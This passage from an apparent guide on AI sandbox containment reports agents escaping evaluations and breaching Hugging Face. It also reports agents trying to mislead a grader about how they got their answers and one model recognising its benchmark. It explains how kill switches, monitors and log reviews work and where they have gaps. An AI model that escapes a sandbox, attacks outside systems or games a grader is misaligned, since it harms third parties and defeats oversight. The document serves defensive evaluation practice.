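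**Check that the tasks are still solvable.** Isolation can break a task by removing something it needs, and agents that get stuck are more likely to probe their surroundings. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22 percent of the tasks, but 93 percent of those that the agents discussed with one another. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

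$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents respond to impossibility or just to difficulty. Either way, running the gold patch or a known exploit inside the finished sandbox will show which tasks the isolation has broken. The agent should also be able to report that a task can't be done. OpenAI has begun to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

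**A team should test the sandbox before testing a model in it.** Even a small team can do this by setting up a harmless server outside the sandbox and having a strong agent, under close watch, try to reach it. The team should repeat the test after every change to the settings, because even an unrelated change can open a gap.

### Stopping and watching the run

Testers should set the rules for stopping before the run starts, and everyone on duty should know they have the authority to use them. In June, on-call staff at OpenAI received a correct alert but let the evaluation continue. In September, another correct alert led to confusion. Under OpenAI's current rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-level alert is false.

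A benchmark tester can be stricter still, because a false alarm only means repeating one attempt, perhaps for a few dollars. The tester can reasonably stop an attempt as soon as the agent tries to contact an address outside the allowed list, uses one of the planted fake keys, or exchanges messages with an agent in another attempt. Spending and time limits are also useful, because long runs had more trouble.

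On 9 November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job gets an ID, and that jobs using agents must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the job's ID is still valid. If someone revokes the ID, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the system itself breaks down.

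CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35-second shutdown begins only when the system receives the order. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide. The shutdown adds about 1 percent to that hour. During those 35 seconds, an agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce another 1,750 tokens, enough for several commands.

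Revoking the ID stops the model's output, but the research process might continue, including any program the agent already started. The tester therefore needs a way to shut down the sandbox as well as the model. OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms.

The test also needs people or software monitoring it for problems. OpenAI's monitoring software checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised access or destructive behaviour, but it was not running on the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. But even a much slower alert would have been useful, since the agents' activity went on for days.

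Such monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model being monitored, which would add about $2,000 to a $10,000 test. Testers can check whether a monitor works by replaying runs in which an agent is known to have misbehaved. OpenAI did this in July with a small set of cases from internal use. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor.

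### Reviewing the logs and reporting failures

A run that raised no alarm can still contain an attempted escape, so someone should read the logs before anyone publishes the score. The most useful things to look for are failed connections, searches for files outside the project, and attempts that took far longer than the others. In July, some of OpenAI's agents tried to mislead the automatic grader about how they got their answers, but they did not manage to alter the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors used. This is a good reason to keep logs outside the sandbox.

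Teams need software to read large logs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. A team planning a hacking test should have such a model ready before the test starts.

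If an agent has reached someone else's system, that organisation needs to know immediately, even before the tester knows exactly what happened. The maker of the faulty software needs a private report so that it can fix the flaw. The tester's colleagues also need to know. The team that saw forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May had information that could have changed the response in July.

A public report can be short. It should give the dates of the failure, its discovery and the shutdown, say who was affected and what has changed since, and leave out instructions that would help someone repeat the escape.

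### What containment costs

OpenAI says that training and most evaluations don't need the live internet. That is easy to believe for coding tests, because most tasks need only a fixed set of packages and some documentation, which the tester can store. Losing internet access matters more when testing agents that use websites on a customer's behalf, because stored pages don't change, go offline or require the agent to log in again. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that many of OpenAI's recent models are for this kind of agent. A good offline score may overstate how well these agents handle real sites.

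Containment also slows research. In August, OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, and many other jobs were waiting for engineers to move them to the new system. An OpenAI security engineer quoted in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) explained that thousands of researchers build and change these environments, which need many different tools and resources.

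Full disconnection would be an even greater burden. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it would essentially mean moving research teams into the data centres, and he doubted that the extra safety would be worth it for a company that did this alone. His objection is strong for everyday training, which involves thousands of people, but much weaker for a two-week hacking test of one unreleased model, because a handful of staff could travel to the data centre.

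### Models that notice the test

An agent may work out that it is being tested, which can change what the result means. The September model guessed the name of its benchmark. The July agents read ExploitGym's paper and published code. Most of them already had the correct answers, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the grader would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks gained them nothing.

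Those agents behaved worse because they were thinking about the test. Others might behave better if they suspect that someone is watching, so a clean record in the sandbox would be weak evidence of how they act in real use. The hundredfold effect of ChatGPT's harness and instructions shows how much behaviour can depend on the setting, but not that awareness caused the difference.

Better isolation may make a test easier to recognise. A web with no pages from the past month, a payment key that never works and an empty customer database give an agent good evidence that it is being tested. Realistic fakes reduce this problem, but they take time to build and can't remove it. The tester can search the logs for mentions of a benchmark or grader and report how often they occur. This search will miss cases where the model recognised the test but left no mention of it in the logs, so good behaviour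 in earlier tests shouldn't justify weaker containment in the next one.

### Are most failures just configuration errors?

There is a good case that sandbox failures are ordinary mistakes. OpenAI traced the September incident to a wrong setting. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. AISI's hardest simulated network also had a misconfigured router. Even in July, some of OpenAI's failures were mundane, such as monitoring left switched off and an alert that staff had set aside. On this view, testers need careful checklists more than new kinds of sandbox.

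The July incident is the main evidence against this view, because the agents used flaws that the software's makers didn't know about and that no checklist would have included. OpenAI's search in the autumn found more such flaws, and METR and Redwood Research then reported several new ones in OpenAI's internal system. According to Diario TI, the outside evaluators had not verified every repair by late October.

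The label "configuration error" can be misleading. A wrong setting may do no harm for years if nobody looks for it, but an agent that tries thousands of things will probably find it. The same number of mistakes can therefore cause more failures as agents improve. The label is also convenient for a company because it suggests a quick repair and sometimes puts the blame on a contractor.

Wrong settings caused most of these few incidents, but not the most serious one. Companies choose what to disclose, so the true proportion could be quite different. A small team testing a released model should still check the settings first, because that is the easiest way to reduce the risk. A developer testing a model at OpenAI's Critical level should assume that at least one layer of the sandbox has an unknown flaw, and make sure the other layers would hold if that layer failed.
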